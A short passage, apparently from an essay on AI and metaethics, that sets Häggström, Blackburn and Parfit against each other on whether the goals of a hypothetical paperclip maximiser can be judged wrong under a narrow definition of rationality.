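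People who choose the narrow definition can still condemn a goal. Häggström doubts that morality is objective, but says he argues about ethics almost every day. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the kind of realism that Parfit defends but is just as certain as Parfit that stomping on babies is wrong. Blackburn could say that a paperclip maximiser is monstrous and that we should stop it. Parfit would add that the maximiser itself has a reason to stop, and redefining "rational" can't establish whether he is right.
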